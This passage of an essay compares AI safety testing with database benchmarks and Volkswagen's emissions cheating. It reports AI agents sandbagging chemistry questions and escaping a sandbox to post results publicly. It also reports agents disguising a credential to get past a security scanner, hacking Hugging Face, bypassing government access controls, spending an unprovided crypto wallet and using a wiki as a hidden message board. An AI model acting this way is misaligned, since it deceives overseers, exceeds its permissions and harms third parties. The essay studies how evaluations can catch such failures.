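| The test can be public | Yes, though models may train on it | Only in part |
| The buyer bears the loss | Mostly | Often other people do |

### Rivals, products, public tests and losses

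AI companies have a commercial reason to check each other's coding scores, and they can buy access to any released model. But a rival would usually need a model without its safeguards to refute a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and the developer doesn't sell that version. The rival may also have little to gain, because if it shows that a competitor's model could help with a cyberattack, customers and regulators may start asking about the rival's own models.

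A rule that companies must test what they sell would have stopped Meta from promoting Llama 4 with a special version's score. Safety testers need to examine more than the product on sale, because a company's staff use models before release and a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents lacked the type of safeguards OpenAI uses for its public models. Hugging Face could not have learned of this danger from tests of those public models, however thorough.

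The TPC publishes its tests in full, so anyone can criticise them. A developer can't safely publish every question from a test on biological weapons, and publishing a test of an agent's behaviour makes the test easier for later models to recognise. If a test is kept private, outsiders have to take someone's word that it was hard enough.

A company that buys a slow database loses its own money, so it has a reason to study the disclosure report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the victims would not be OpenAI's customers. Smaller failures can fall on customers, which gives them good reason to demand better tests. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an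 AI-written summary of press coverage, describes users whose files and entire databases were deleted by the model.

### When a low score helps the seller

A database vendor that tested its product half-heartedly would publish a low score and lose sales, but an AI company that wants to report that its agent can't carry out a cyberattack benefits from a half-hearted test. It can give the agent a basic scaffold, allow one short attempt at each task, and still report the results accurately.

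Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change a score a lot. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's, although the two tests may have used different problems. If these had been scores on a test of dangerous skills that required stronger safeguards at 20%, OpenAI could have avoided the safeguards by choosing the weaker setup.

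The number of attempts matters too. If an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will most likely record a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure that a 30-minute test would have missed. During an internal test, a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model was running in a sandbox, a barrier meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had given up, but this one searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results publicly.

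This one incident doesn't show how much dangerous capabilities generally increase with better elicitation, or that companies hold back on purpose when they test for them. Companies have good reasons to try hard, because an attack using a model they had called harmless would be a disaster for them. They also want high scores on similar skills for marketing, so readers can compare the setups used for the two kinds of test. If a company advertises its agent's coding score at the highest effort setting with a specialised scaffold, it should use a setup at least as strong when it tests whether the agent can hack.

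Outside testers don't benefit from a low score, and they can find problems the company missed. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses.

A model can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research ran in 2025, o3 read that a model might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry, and its written reasoning showed it choosing to get some chemistry questions wrong. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke this, so the result doesn't show how often sandbagging happens in ordinary tests. OpenAI added sandbagging to the research categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to its *Detecting and reducing scheming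 in AI models*. The company also concedes that its results on scheming depend on being able to read and trust a model's reasoning, and it considers the field unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

Testers can sometimes catch sandbagging from the score alone. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing should get about 25 right. It would get ten or fewer right less than once in 5,000 tests, so a score of ten suggests that the model could identify many of the correct answers and avoided them. But if a model aimed for 25, its score would look like guessing. In that case, testers can compare the score with one from a version of the test that mentions no consequences, or give the model a little training on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than that training could explain.

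### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Emissions testing is a closer precedent for safety claims than database benchmarking. Car makers want low readings and run most of the tests themselves, and most of the people who breathe the exhaust are not their customers.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The official test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. According to the EPA's notice to the company, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses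 Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure.

Outsiders found the problem by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. The award was about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the results with the legal limit of about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

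| Car | In the laboratory | On five test routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hilly rural roads |

The engineers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 g/km, six times the limit and 16 times its laboratory result.

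Real driving varies more than a laboratory test, so some difference was normal. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says a gap of three or four times would not have surprised the team, but a gap of 20 times indicated that the car was controlling its emissions differently. The BMW stayed within the limit on most of the same routes, which showed that a diesel car could do so and made an innocent explanation harder to believe. Still, the team had only three cars and no access to the software, and it didn't accuse anyone of cheating. The EPA did that 16 months later, in September 2015. By January 2017 Volkswagen faced $4.3 billion in US civil and criminal penalties.

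Why had certification missed it? EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's three reasons:

- Diesels were a very small share of passenger vehicles, so they received no special attention.
- Volkswagen had not disclosed the software feature, although the rules required it to.
- The EPA relied on standard tests and had no way to detect software that recognised them.

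The agency tested some vehicles in its own laboratory to check manufacturers' figures. But repeating the standard test didn't expose the software, which could recognise the test in any laboratory. Anyone trying to reproduce a score inflated by Intel's Xalan optimisation would have had the same problem.

The EPA now varies its standard tests, adds new ones and measures emissions on the road. The Inspector General concluded that these controls work, and the EPA has used them to catch other manufacturers. An AI tester could similarly vary its scenarios and examine what an agent does in real use.

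Agents are harder to test in this way because their worst failures are rare. The Jetta exceeded the limit on every route, so one car was enough to reveal the problem. But suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it, and a tester would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a week, about ten would involve such a failure.

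OpenAI has run a test on roughly this scale for conversations. It replayed about 100,000 public conversations with each of five models and used another model to check the new replies for 19 kinds of problem. It then compared the rates with estimates from real use, based on at least about 200,000 conversations for each model. This is the right comparison for a claim about how a model tends to behave, but outsiders can't repeat it because only the developer has its customers' conversations.

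### OpenAI's tests and its agents' behaviour in 2026

The clearest comparison between safety tests and later use also comes from the model that posted its results publicly. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods. When some OpenAI staff used the model, the company saw kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner spotted a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

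OpenAI suspended access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. These results are weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because every task came from a past failure. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later, in July, it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards since access was restored.

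OpenAI was slower to tell the public about other incidents. From mid-May 2026 its agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which they used as a message board. The company knew for weeks but didn't disclose this until outside researchers published their evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already described. On 16 September the company introduced a framework for reporting such incidents and published six cases. The framework is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so OpenAI can still leave cases out.

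By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them took place in May or June but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money in it to complete a task. OpenAI found out in September.

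### What incident reports reveal about earlier tests

Reports like these can expose specific faults in a test. In the hospital case, the AI model grading the agent's research marked some answers correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had got the data, so the test could reward behaviour that OpenAI later classed as critical. In the wallet case, the misbehaviour was detected late. If OpenAI had calculated its agents' rate of misbehaviour in July from the cases it knew about, the result would have been too low.

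But nobody can calculate a rate from the 19 cases, because OpenAI hasn't said how many runs they came from. The total also depends on how hard the company looks and what it chooses to publish, so a rival that has published nothing isn't necessarily safer.

The cases are also weaker evidence about released products than they may seem. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the first six all came from training or evaluation, and the wallet case also happened during testing. The cases contradict the assumption that testing is harmless, but not a claim that customers are safe, because customers use a later version with more safeguards.

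A failure in real use doesn't prove that an earlier test was bad. A good test of 1,000 tasks will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. To judge the test, a reader needs to know whether it covered that kind of failure, how many tasks it used, and what result the company had predicted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. An agent's written reasoning is especially useful because it can help explain why the agent acted as it did.

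The worst incidents may go unreported. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and took steps to hide something. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to be on the list.

### The best case for the older safeguards

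Stricter versions of the database industry's rules could fix many of these problems. Run rules could require companies to test for dangerous abilities with their best scaffold, a large budget, many attempts and no safeguards. Companies would then disclose results that outsiders can assess, such as that the agent failed in 50 attempts of eight hours each, instead of vaguely claiming that it "cannot" do something. An auditor could repeat some of the tests and try harder to get the agent to succeed.

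Challenges to safety claims could work even better than challenges to database scores did. A rival who doubted a TPC-C score had to show that it was wrong by 2% or more, or that the vendor had broken a rule. Someone who doubts a company's claim that its agent can't do a dangerous task needs to show only one genuine success. The challenger would have to report it confidentially, and the company would have to reopen its assessment.

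A deadline for reporting would also help. The TPC gives a vendor seven days to answer a complaint, while OpenAI sometimes took months to notice an incident. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, but it could be required to search its logs regularly and publish how many runs it searched, so that readers could calculate the rate of incidents.

Some evidence also suggests that learning from incidents works. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real failures, it also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, but buyers want benchmark improvements to carry over to real use in this way.

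These measures would make a narrow claim about a particular model under stated conditions much more credible. They would not settle the wider question of whether the company as a whole is handling its risks well.

### Internal use, company decisions and untested hazards

A benchmark for buyers doesn't need to cover products that aren't for sale, but an AI company may use its most capable model internally for months before release. If the model misbehaves during that time, it may do so with access to the company's own systems and more freedom than a customer would give it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to include internal use, and their higher AI Assurance Levels would let auditors examine that use closely.

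Scores also don't show what a company does with them. According to the summary of the GPT-5.6 file deletions, OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. If that is accurate, the company had at least part of the relevant information and released the model anyway. A better test would not have settled whether that was reasonable. OpenAI has also made cautious decisions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to the blog thezvi. To judge either decision, an auditor would need to know who made it, what evidence they had and whether anyone could overrule them.

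Some hazards have no test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Brundage and colleagues would add social effects such as addiction to AI. Testers can't easily reproduce these effects before release because they develop over months and across many users. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A database buyer can safely ignore whatever TPC-C doesn't measure if the business doesn't depend on it. But the people who ran the German wiki had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents and had no test result to consult.
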